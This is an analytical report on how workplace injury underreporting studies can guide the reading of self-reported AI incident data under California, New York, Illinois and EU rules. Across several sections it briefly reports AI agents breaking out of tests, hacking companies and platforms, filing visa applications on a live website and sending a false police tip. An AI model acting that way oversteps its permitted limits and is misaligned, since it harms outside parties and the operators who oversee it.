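# What workplace injury underreporting teaches about self-reported AI incident data

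## Injury logs and AI incident reports: who records what, and for whom

In the United States, official figures on workplace injuries are based on employers' own records. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, requires employers with more than ten workers to log their workers' injuries and illnesses, except in certain low-hazard industries. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's labour statistics office, asks a sample of employers to copy their logged cases into a survey, and it estimates national totals from the answers. This system is cheap and covers the whole country, but some injuries are known to be missing from the logs. Researchers have spent decades comparing the survey with insurance claims and hospital records. Gunter (2016), an economist at the Bureau, wrote in *An update on SOII undercount research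 activities* that the Bureau's own studies had confirmed an undercount but had not settled how large it was.

AI developers have begun to work under similar rules. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents involving them. New York and Illinois follow in January 2027, and the European Union has its own reporting requirement. An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits, though each law defines it differently. Nobody has decades of research on how complete these reports are. Workplace injury records are one of the few sources of evidence on what happens when companies record their own failures.

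### From a broken wrist to three records

Suppose a warehouse worker falls from a loading dock on a Friday and breaks a wrist. At first, the employer relies on the worker, or a colleague who saw the fall, to tell a supervisor. A doctor sets the bone and tells the worker to stay home until Wednesday.

Someone in the warehouse office, perhaps a safety manager or a personnel clerk, then decides whether the injury is recordable, meaning that OSHA requires the employer to enter it in its own log. An injury is recordable if work caused or contributed to it and it led to time off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. A work-related broken bone is recordable even if it led to none of these. The employer has seven calendar days to enter the injury in the OSHA log (Form 300). No official looks at the entry when the employer makes it, but an OSHA inspector can ask to see the log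 later. In 2025 the maximum fine was $16,550 for an ordinary violation and about ten times that for a wilful one.

The employer also decides how to classify the case. If the worker misses at least one calendar day after the day of the injury, it is a case with days away from work. If the warehouse gives the worker a desk job for the week, it is a case of job transfer or restriction, which looks milder in the statistics. Days away are counted by the calendar, so a worker who returns on Wednesday has been away for four days, Saturday to Tuesday, even if only two of them were shifts. When officials in four states interviewed employers in 2013 and early 2014, many said they counted shifts. Gunter reports that most employers recognised an invented case as recordable, but many did not record it as one with days away. This mattered for the statistics because the Bureau then collected details of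 the worker and the accident only for cases with days away.

For most injuries, the log stays with the employer, who posts a yearly summary in the workplace. Since January 2024, a rule has also required establishments with 100 or more employees in the more hazardous industries to send OSHA data on individual cases. Employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours, and an in-patient hospitalization or the loss of a limb or an eye within 24 hours. They don't have to make these reports for injuries such as a broken wrist treated at a clinic without a hospital stay.

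The wrist injury reaches the national figures through the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII), a yearly survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chooses which employers to survey, and the law requires them to respond. Each employer decides what to report, either copying from the log or, in some workplaces, reconstructing the year from whatever papers exist. A case missing from the log will usually be missing from the survey too. The Bureau uses the responses only for statistics and has no power to fine anyone for an injury.

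A third record comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured workers. The rules vary by state, but workers have a reason to file a claim because the insurance covers medical care and part of their lost wages. An insurer, a state fund or, at some large companies, the employer itself then accepts or refuses the claim. Washington State runs a fund that most employers must pay into, so state officials hold the claims. Researchers can match these claims against the SOII to see whether employers reported the same injuries, a technique known as record linkage. Only about 70 percent of the Washington claims from 2002 to 2011 that belonged in the SOII appeared there.

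The two systems differ by design. A state may refuse to compensate an injury that OSHA requires employers to record, or compensate one that OSHA does not. Gunter describes many employers who filled in the OSHA log using their state's compensation rules, which wrongly adds some cases and omits others. If the insurer denies the wrist claim, such an employer may in good faith leave the injury off the log too. Even so, fractures are among the injuries most likely to be recorded. The Washington researchers found acute injuries such as fractures and bruises in both sets of records more often than sprains, strains and slow-developing disorders, which are harder to see and easier to dispute.

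### Who must report an AI incident

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally at the time. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this design as trusting companies to disclose evidence of risk and empowering government bodies to verify it.

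New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports there will go to the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois followed in July with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires developers to report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Both states give developers 72 hours to report. In Illinois, that period begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which should make it harder to delay the deadline by keeping an internal investigation open.

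The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists a maximum of $1 million in California, and of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in the other two states. The laws define a "large" frontier developer as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. Smaller developers may face no fine at all, because although California requires every frontier developer to report, the penalty clause, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, names only large ones. The Illinois bill's penalty clause also named only large developers in the version that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage.

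In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the same companies. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. A company that signs it promises a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems such as hiring software, who report to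 national authorities instead.

Sources disagree about whether the US federal government requires AI companies to report incidents. In early October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The White House had just set up a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which responded by demanding that all AI companies disclose and remedy such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays a report by the news site Axios that the task force called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. The same statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later the task force's leaders warned companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to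 take responsibility", but their first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, concluded at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of its limits. On that evidence, the October demand is best read as a request backed by political pressure. Congress may change this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI in early December, all still proposals.

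| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum fine for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or limb | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
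| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the code of practice | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
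| US federal demand of October 2026 | No clear legal force | AI companies, to the federal government | Immediately | None stated |

Outsiders will see little of what companies file. California and Illinois exempt the reports from their public-records laws, and the EU Act requires the AI Office to keep the reports it receives confidential. The two states will publish yearly summaries with the names removed, from January 2027 in California and by January 2029 in Illinois. These summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

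The federal government has also issued voluntary guidance that covers more than any of the state laws. In October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for companies that train and test AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that these practices define an incident to include significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not. The state laws, which carry fines, mostly apply only when there is death, injury or catastrophic damage.

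A separate federal task force proposal would give at least 12 months of regulatory leniency to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a think-tank newsletter. The proposal is aimed at businesses hit by AI-driven cyberattacks, and it is not clear that a developer reporting on its own model would benefit.

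### Three kinds of AI incident data

Figures on AI incidents come from mandatory reports, voluntary company disclosures, and public databases that volunteers and researchers compile from news stories. People often quote these figures as if they all measured the same thing.

Mandatory reports are the closest equivalent to the SOII, since a law defines what belongs in them and a government office receives them. They are also the newest, and the public has seen almost nothing of them so far.

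Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents in 2026 comes from voluntary disclosure, which varies widely in quality. After agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside group investigate. It also reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. When another of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologised for the delay and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. According to Fischer and Presta, the public learned of it nearly two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked Google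 for comment. Readers cannot tell from these disclosures how many other incidents the companies examined but did not disclose.

A company can also report an incident late because it doesn't know the incident happened. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the department in early October. Hoefer uses the episode to show that reporting delays can be measured from more than one starting point. Under a rule like California's, which counts from discovery, the two months before anyone noticed would not count as lateness. Employers are seldom unaware of an injury like a broken wrist, because the injured worker can tell them.

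The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that began in 2020, and the OECD's incident monitor both work from press coverage. They have no legal threshold for including an incident, and they cover harms that no frontier AI law mentions, such as fraud with cloned voices or a wrongful arrest after a bad face match. Their totals rise when more incidents happen, but also when journalists take more interest. They are also not independent of the companies, since a good share of the stories begin with a company's own announcement. Finding the same event in a company's blog post and a news database therefore confirms much less than finding the same wrist injury in an OSHA log and a compensation claim. AI has no counterpart to workers' compensation, where the injured person starts a record of the event to get paid.

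### Underreporting and undercount

Underreporting and an undercount are different things, though people use the words interchangeably. Underreporting is a failure to record or pass on a case that the rules require someone to report. An undercount is the gap between a published figure and the true number of events, including events the rules never covered. Underreporting produces an undercount, but a figure can be far too low even when everyone follows the rules.

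If the warehouse worker came from a staffing agency but the warehouse supervised the worker day to day, OSHA's rules would require the warehouse, not the agency, to record the wrist injury. In the four-state interviews, many establishments that supervised temporary workers did not record those workers' injuries. This is underreporting because the injury is recordable, and the employer has broken the rule whether it left the injury out deliberately or didn't know the rule.

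AI reporting can also miss incidents because the legal definition doesn't cover them. Fischer and Presta write that by the end of November 2026, no breakout had clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident that the three states share in substance. The agents that entered Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three companies in Gemini's test did not kill or injure anyone. California's first yearly summary could therefore show no incidents for 2026 even if every developer complied in full. Only a change in the definition can close this gap, so heavier fines and closer inspection would not help. The definition of a recordable injury, by contrast, already covers the temporary worker's wrist, but that case still needs an employer who knows the definition and applies it.

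In both systems, the party that may suffer from a report decides whether to file it. If the warehouse records more injuries, it can face an inspection or lose a client who screens contractors by their injury rates. An AI developer's candid report records what failed and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. The problem is greater in Illinois, because the Attorney General receives the reports and is also the only official who can sue over a violation. The three state laws also let members of the public file reports (in New York's case, according to the insurance publisher IRMI), but someone outside the company will rarely know what a model did during a test.

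## Estimating how many cases a self-reported count misses

Researchers can't tell from an employer's injury log alone how many injuries are missing from it. To investigate, they need a second list of the same kind of event, made by someone else. They match the two lists case by case, which is called record linkage, and count how many cases on each list are missing from the other. With some further assumptions, they can also use capture-recapture to estimate how many cases are on neither list. Wildlife biologists use this method to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

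### Matching the records

Making the two lists comparable takes much of the work. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) compared SOII records with paid workers' compensation claims from six states for 1998 to 2001. The SOII's individual records covered injuries that kept someone off work for at least one full day afterward. Compensation for lost wages started only after a waiting period, which was three days in five of the states and seven in New Mexico. The study therefore kept only injuries with absences long enough to belong on both lists. It also left out mines, railroads, small farms, temporary employment agencies and a few other groups because one of the two systems covered them differently or not at all.

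Then they linked the remaining records. They counted two records as the same injury if eight details matched exactly, including the employer's identification number, the worker's surname and the date of injury. This step produced 90 to 95 percent of the links. For records still unlinked, a computer program ranked the most likely pairs, and two people judged whether each pair was a match.

The SOII samples establishments (single shops or plants), but compensation data usually identify only the firm. If a claim from a restaurant chain has no counterpart in the SOII, the restaurant may have failed to report the injury, or the Bureau of Labor Statistics may never have surveyed that restaurant. Boden and Ozonoff could not cleanly tell these cases apart, so they used each firm's employment figures to estimate how many unmatched claims came from sites outside the sample, and gave the unmatched claims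 less weight to account for them.

AI incidents would be harder to match than injuries. Two records of the same injury share a named worker and a date, but two records of the same AI incident may share only a model, an approximate date and a loose description. People can also disagree about what counts as one incident. Google's Gemini entered three companies during a single test, which might appear as one incident on one list and three on another.

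### From two lists to a total

Suppose that a developer lists 40 incidents for a year, and an outside source, say a network of security researchers, lists 30 under the same definition. Twelve incidents are on both lists. (The numbers are invented.)

The developer has listed 12 of the outside source's 30 incidents, or 40 percent. If those 30 were as likely as any other incident to reach the developer's list, then the developer has listed about 40 percent of all incidents. Its list has 40 incidents, so the estimated total is 100 (40 × 30 / 12). Together, the two lists contain 58 different incidents, which leaves an estimated 42 on neither.

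| | On the outside list | Not on the outside list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's list | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not on the developer's list | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

An estimate from so few matches is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 130 incidents, and that accounts only for chance. Matching errors also change the estimate. If the person comparing the lists overlooked two true matches, the overlap would be 10 and the estimate would rise to 120. If they counted three false matches, the overlap would be 15 and the estimate would fall to 80.

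### When the lists are not independent

The formula assumes that an incident on one list is just as likely as any other incident to be on the other list. An odds ratio (OR) measures departures from this assumption. Among incidents on the outside list, the odds that the developer also listed them are 12 to 18. Among the rest, the odds are 28 to n, where n is the number of incidents on neither list. The OR is the first odds divided by the second, and it equals 1 when the lists are independent. Solving for n gives OR × 28 × 18 / 12, or OR × 42.

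| Odds ratio | Incidents on neither list | Estimated total | Developer's capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 79 | 51% |
| 1 (independent) | 42 | 100 | 40% |
| 2 | 84 | 142 | 28% |
| 5 | 210 | 268 | 15% |

We can't tell from the two lists which row is right, because the counts 12, 28 and 18 fit all four rows. Boden and Ozonoff note that estimating the dependence would require a third source or additional assumptions.

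The OR can be above 1 even if the people who make the lists have no contact, because the same kinds of incident may be more likely to appear on both lists. Suppose there are really 100 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 50 quiet. The developer lists 40 of the conspicuous ones and 10 of the quiet ones, and outsiders list 30 and 5. If the lists are independent within each group, 24 conspicuous incidents and 1 quiet one will be on both. The formula gives 50 × 35 / 25 = 70 for all the incidents together, which is 30 too few. It gives 50 for each group separately, which adds up to the correct 100. Researchers therefore divide cases into groups or adjust for their traits in a regression, but they can only do this for traits that are in the records. Boden and Ozonoff adjusted for the worker's age, sex and time in the job, the industry, the size of the employer and the type of injury, and their estimates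 barely changed.

With injuries, there are good reasons to expect an OR above 1. In some workplaces the same person fills in the survey and files the compensation claim, and an injury the worker never mentions to a supervisor rarely reaches either system. If the OR is above 1, assuming independence makes the employer's count look more complete than it is.

The AI case could be worse, since many news-based databases pick up incidents from the developers' own announcements. If an outside source copied all 30 of its incidents from the developer's list of 40, the overlap would be 30, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 30 = 40, and the developer would appear to have reported every incident. A useful outside list has to come from people who would have noticed the incidents without the developer's help. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* names some candidates. Besides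 AI firms, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies that AI agents had breached.

Even these sources would tend to notice the same conspicuous events as the developer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test in summer 2026, AI developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Companies found these incidents once they had a reason to look, so an estimate based on two lists compiled a month earlier would probably have been too low.

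The OR can also be below 1. Researchers may publish only the incidents that a company has kept quiet about, or a company may see no point in listing what a newspaper has already printed. Either makes the overlap between the lists artificially small, so the formula overstates the number of missing incidents. Researchers studying AI incidents should find out how each list was compiled before choosing a range of odds ratios, and publish the whole range.

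### What the injury studies found

Assuming the two sources were independent, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the SOII captured between 51 percent of eligible injuries in New Mexico and 76 percent in West Virginia. These are percentages of the estimated total, which includes injuries on neither list. Boden and Ozonoff then repeated the calculation with odds ratios of 3 and 5.

| State | SOII capture rate, OR 1 | SOII capture rate, OR 3 | SOII capture rate, OR 5 | Workers' compensation capture rate, OR 1 | Workers' compensation capture rate, OR 5 |
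|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 55% | 53% | 52% | 93% | 84% |
| West Virginia | 76% | 73% | 71% | 91% | 85% |
| Oregon | 56% | 49% | 45% | 77% | 61% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 58% | 53% | 75% | 61% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 43% | 37% | 67% | 45% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 58% | 53% | 65% | 52% |

The assumption that the lists are independent matters little in Washington, where the compensation system appears to hold almost every eligible injury, so few injuries are missing from both lists and multiplying their number by five barely changes the estimate. It matters a great deal in New Mexico, where both lists have large gaps. A capture-recapture estimate is therefore most reliable when one list is already nearly complete, and no list of AI incidents is known to be nearly complete.

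If the two sources are assumed to be independent, the SOII missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries across the six states, the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. If the odds of an injury being reported to one source are instead five times higher when it is reported to the other (an odds ratio of 5), the SOII missed more than 610,000. Even without an assumption about how the sources are related, Boden and Ozonoff's unadjusted counts show that the SOII held only 54 to 76 percent of the injuries that appeared in at least one source.

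Oregon's population survey, which Boden and Ozonoff cite, gives some idea of the true odds ratio. It implied that 61 percent of injuries in 2002 and 54 percent in 2001 reached workers' compensation. Their estimate for Oregon was 77 percent if the sources were independent and 61 percent if the odds ratio was 5. The survey also asked workers about injuries without lost time, which they are less likely to claim for, so it probably overstates the dependence between sources. Still, it suggests that the estimates assuming independence overstate the share of injuries that the official systems capture.

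The estimate for Michigan is much lower. Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed...*, matched people in the SOII with people in the state's compensation records for absences of more than seven days from 1999 to 2001. The SOII accounted for 30,800 cases a year. That was 39 percent of the 79,379 cases found in the two sources together, and 32 percent of the 95,033 estimated by capture-recapture.

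Several features of the Michigan study may have lowered its capture rate. Boden and Ozonoff suspect its handling of firms with many sites, because the available data did not reliably distinguish one site from another. The Michigan researchers also used disputed compensation claims, while Boden and Ozonoff used only paid ones. The disputed claims did not record the length of absence, but the state estimated that 75 percent of them involved at least seven days off.

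Rosenman and colleagues estimated that Michigan had 869,034 work injuries and illnesses a year, about three times the official 281,567. They divided the official total by the 32 percent capture rate. But that rate came from cases with absences of more than a week, and the official total includes injuries with no absence at all. The estimate is correct only if employers omit minor and serious cases at the same rate, which the matching did not test. The same article also compares whole companies across five databases, without matching individual workers, and finds that the SOII held 74 percent of all cases in the same years. This method assumes that cases from the same company in different databases are the same people, which hides many omissions, so the 74 percent figure is probably too high.

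In 2004, J. Paul Leigh of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues produced an earlier estimate with a wider range, using statistical models instead of matched individuals. According to Ergoweb's *Government Statistics Not Giving Accurate Injury Counts*, they concluded that the SOII missed between 33 and 69 percent of non-fatal injuries. They also noted that the survey excludes one in five workers by design, including the self-employed, government employees and people on small farms. Part of the undercount they describe would therefore exist even if every employer followed the rules.

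The 70 percent figure comes from the longest series, which covers Washington State's claims from 2002 to 2011. It is the share of injuries on one list that also appear on another, and it includes no estimate of injuries missing from both. Boden and Ozonoff's unadjusted Washington counts for 1998 to 2001 give 52 percent on the same measure. Employers may have become better at reporting between the two periods, but the studies also differed in which claims they kept and how they matched them between lists, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement.

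A 1998 capture-recapture study in the Netherlands, cited by Boden and Ozonoff, estimated that employers reported 35.6 percent of workplace injuries to the government. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers with 70,063 and 44,075 injuries, 31,189 of which appeared on both. The simple formula puts about 16,000 injuries on neither register. After adjusting for sex, age and country of birth, the study estimated 13,522. It also found that 22.6 percent of injuries to workers in insecure jobs went unreported, against 15 percent for those in standard jobs. Such differences in reporting distort comparisons between groups as well as totals, because the group with worse reporting looks safer than it is.

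Fatal injuries allow a better check on the method, since countries keep more records of deaths. In Norway, *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compared capture-recapture estimates from two registers with the number of deaths found in four, and the figures agreed. This is encouraging, but the comparison would not have revealed a death missing from all four registers, and deaths are harder to overlook than sprains. In the United States, Rosenman and colleagues recall, a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report showed that the Bureau's estimates missed half of acute work-related deaths. The Bureau responded with a census of fatal injuries that draws on many sources and does not depend on employers answering a survey. The Bureau has no such census for non-fatal injuries.

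### The Bureau's objections

John Ruser, who led the Bureau's injury statistics, reviewed the early matching studies in 2008 and again in *Allegations of Undercounting in the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. The Bureau's main objection to such studies is that differences in scope can be mistaken for underreporting. A compensation claim may lack a matching SOII record for reasons other than the employer concealing or forgetting the injury.

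For example, an insurer may pay part of the wages of someone who came back to work on shorter hours. Under OSHA's rules, that worker may count as having had restricted duties but no days away. The SOII's total would then include the injury, but there would be no individual record to match to the claim. Timing causes further mismatches. Employers usually return the survey early in the following year, so an injury that comes to light afterwards will be missing from it even if the employer records it promptly.

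Interviews with employers support part of this objection. When researchers asked about specific compensation claims that had no match in the survey, they found that many employers had correctly left the case out, even though the compensation data suggested otherwise. Others had wrongly applied the insurance rules instead of OSHA's. A study that only compares databases would count both kinds of omission as underreporting.

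Boden and Ozonoff's Washington counts give a sense of how much out-of-scope claims could distort an estimate of underreporting. Of 200,254 claims, 104,664 had a match in the SOII and 95,590 did not. If half of the unmatched claims never belonged in the SOII, it would hold 69 percent of the in-scope claims instead of 52 percent, and nearly a third would still be missing. For the SOII to hold 95 percent, about 94 percent of the unmatched claims would have to be out of scope. So high a share is hard to believe, because Boden and Ozonoff had already removed the industries and short absences that most obviously did not belong.

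The objection does weaken Boden and Ozonoff's claim that their basic estimate is the most the SOII could have captured. They reason that the two sources probably overlap more than independent ones would, but this makes the estimate an upper limit only if the matching is accurate and every claim belongs in both systems. Out-of-scope claims and missed matches make the SOII look less complete than it is, and dependence between the sources has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured both effects well enough to say which is larger in a given state.

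Other evidence does not rely on matching. Boden and Ozonoff cite a study of the National Health Interview Survey, which asks households about their health. The study found an injury rate in private industry 1.4 times the Bureau's, implying that the SOII captures about 70 percent of injuries. Household surveys have weaknesses, such as faulty memory, but they avoid errors caused by confusing insurance rules with OSHA rules.

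After the early studies, several agencies and a university researcher spent three years on further work and presented their results to the Bureau in 2012, according to *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*. Gunter later concluded that the undercount is real but its size is unsettled, which is fair. The evidence that employers' reports omit a substantial share of eligible lost-time injuries holds up against the objections because it comes from several states and more than one method. But the objections do rule out a single national correction factor. Boden and Ozonoff declined to extend their results beyond six states and warned against comparing states' injury rates when reporting differs so much between them. The claim that Michigan's true total was three times the official one is even weaker than the case for a national factor.

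### AI incidents in securities filings

The closest AI counterpart to these matching studies uses company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026. They could link 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies, mostly Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. For each linked incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that the company filed over the following 12 months.

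Only 4 of the 307 incidents, or 1.3 percent, appeared in the filings as specific events. For another 3, the company reported a lawsuit or investigation without properly describing the incident behind it. For 278, the filings had only general language about that kind of technology or harm, and for 22 the researchers found nothing related. The incidents that appeared tended to have cost money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a home-buying business that relied on an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit.

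The Bureau's objection about scope applies much more strongly here than to injuries. OSHA requires an employer to record every injury that meets a definition. Under securities law, disclosure depends on whether information is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. A chatbot's false statement about a private person can do real harm without mattering to an investor in Alphabet. The figure of 4 out of 307 is therefore not a capture rate, and it doesn't show that companies conceal almost 99 percent of their AI incidents.

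No rule required the companies to report these events just because they were AI incidents. Listed companies must report material cybersecurity incidents in a dedicated section of Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, but Chincholikar and Chawla found no comparable US duty for AI incidents during the period they studied. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, also found no broad US requirement for developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some of the 307 incidents may still have been material under the general disclosure rules. Chincholikar and Chawla did not try to determine which, and they say their figure does not imply any breach of the law.

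So we can't calculate an underreporting rate, because we don't know how many incidents were material and therefore had to be reported. If only the 7 incidents that appeared in the filings in some form were material, companies reported everything they had to, but if 70 were material, they reported a tenth. The study shows only that an investor relying solely on these filings would learn of almost none of the incidents that journalists had already covered.

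The matching looks sound. A second researcher reviewed 80 deliberately difficult cases and chose the same company 82.5 percent of the time. The team also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents where the search had found no specific disclosure, and found no disclosures that the search had missed. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7 percent, or roughly 20 of the 300 incidents without a substantive disclosure. Even then, the filings would identify fewer than one in ten incidents.

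A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), reached nearly the same figure. It combined three public databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to companies with SEC filings both before and after the event. The companies themselves reported 33 of the matched incidents, or 1.7 percent. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies draw on the AI Incident Database and the same few large companies dominate both samples.

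Allmendinger and colleagues also show how much the result depends on what counts as a match. In their main test, a company's filings matched an incident if they named the same type of risk, using 24 categories. The filings covered half of the incidents by that test, 58 percent with seven broader categories, and 74 percent when any mention of an AI harm counted. The same incidents and filings can therefore yield a figure of 2 percent or 74 percent. Only the lower figure bears on incident reporting, because a warning that AI systems may make errors is not a report that one did.

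Disclosure also varied widely by type of harm. The filings named the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mention a harm in their filings once someone can make them pay for it. The data are consistent with this, but the researchers didn't measure costs, so they cannot rule out that some expensive incidents went unmentioned.

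*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI risks to existing filings and points to the cybersecurity rule, which gives companies four days to report a material event. A similar rule for AI incidents would at least create a reporting duty, so researchers could measure compliance with it. It would still miss many events, because companies would have to report only material ones and private companies don't file these reports. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which they excluded because it is private, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

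## Finding where cases drop out between the event and the report

The matching studies show that employers' reports miss many eligible injuries, but not why each one is missing. The worker may have kept quiet, a clerk may have put the injury in the wrong column, or a manager may have left it out on purpose. The remedy depends on the cause. Training record keepers, for example, won't help if the worker never mentioned the injury.

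### Filters between the event and the count

*Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) describes the path from injury to statistic as a series of filters, an idea adapted from Australian research. For an injury to reach the SOII, the worker must notice it, connect it with work, decide that reporting it is worth the risk, and tell a supervisor. The supervisor must accept that the problem is genuine and that work caused it. The worker must then take a day off, move to restricted work or get medical treatment that the supervisor hears about. Finally, someone must enter the case in the log, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics must have sampled that workplace.

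Five steps are enough to describe the path from event to report in most reporting systems. Someone notices the event and tells the company, which then classifies it, records it and passes it on in time.

Modest losses at each step compound into a large total loss. If each of the five steps keeps 80 percent of the cases that reach it, about 33 percent get through all five (0.8⁵). Making one step perfect would raise that share to 41 percent, and raising every step to 90 percent would bring it to 59 percent.

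The steps in a real reporting chain rarely lose cases at the same rate. Suppose that people notice only 20 percent of events and that each later step keeps 95 percent of the cases that reach it. About 16 percent of events are then reported. Perfecting one of the later steps adds less than a percentage point, while doubling the share of events that people notice doubles the share reported. A designer should therefore look for the weakest step before trying to improve any of them.

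Each percentage applies only to the cases that reach that step. An inspector who finds that a company copied its whole log correctly into the survey learns nothing about injuries that were never logged. Similarly, the Washington comparison starts from compensation claims, so it leaves out every injury for which nobody filed one. In that state, the worker and a doctor file the claim together, and the state then notifies the employer. Employers had therefore been told about the 30 percent of eligible claims that were missing from the SOII.

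Far more cases can drop out at the early steps. Azaroff and colleagues cite a study of 98 employees at several industrial plants. More than 85 percent had a work-related injury or illness, and for 30 percent the problem had led to lost time or work restrictions, but fewer than 5 percent had officially reported one. Some feared being disciplined or seen as complainers. Among hospital service workers in Baltimore, 42 of the 108 who had been injured in the previous year had failed to report at least one injury. Many thought the injury too minor, although 64 percent of those who answered a question about treatment said that theirs had needed medical care. These were small studies of particular workplaces, so they can't give a national rate. Kyung, Lee and colleagues later found 20 American studies of the same problem (*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*,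 2023).

Illnesses can drop out of the count at the first step because nobody connects them with work. In Massachusetts, researchers read the charts of 67 asthma patients and judged that work had caused or aggravated the disease in 14. Doctors had asked only two of these 14 patients about their jobs and had noted work-related symptoms in none.

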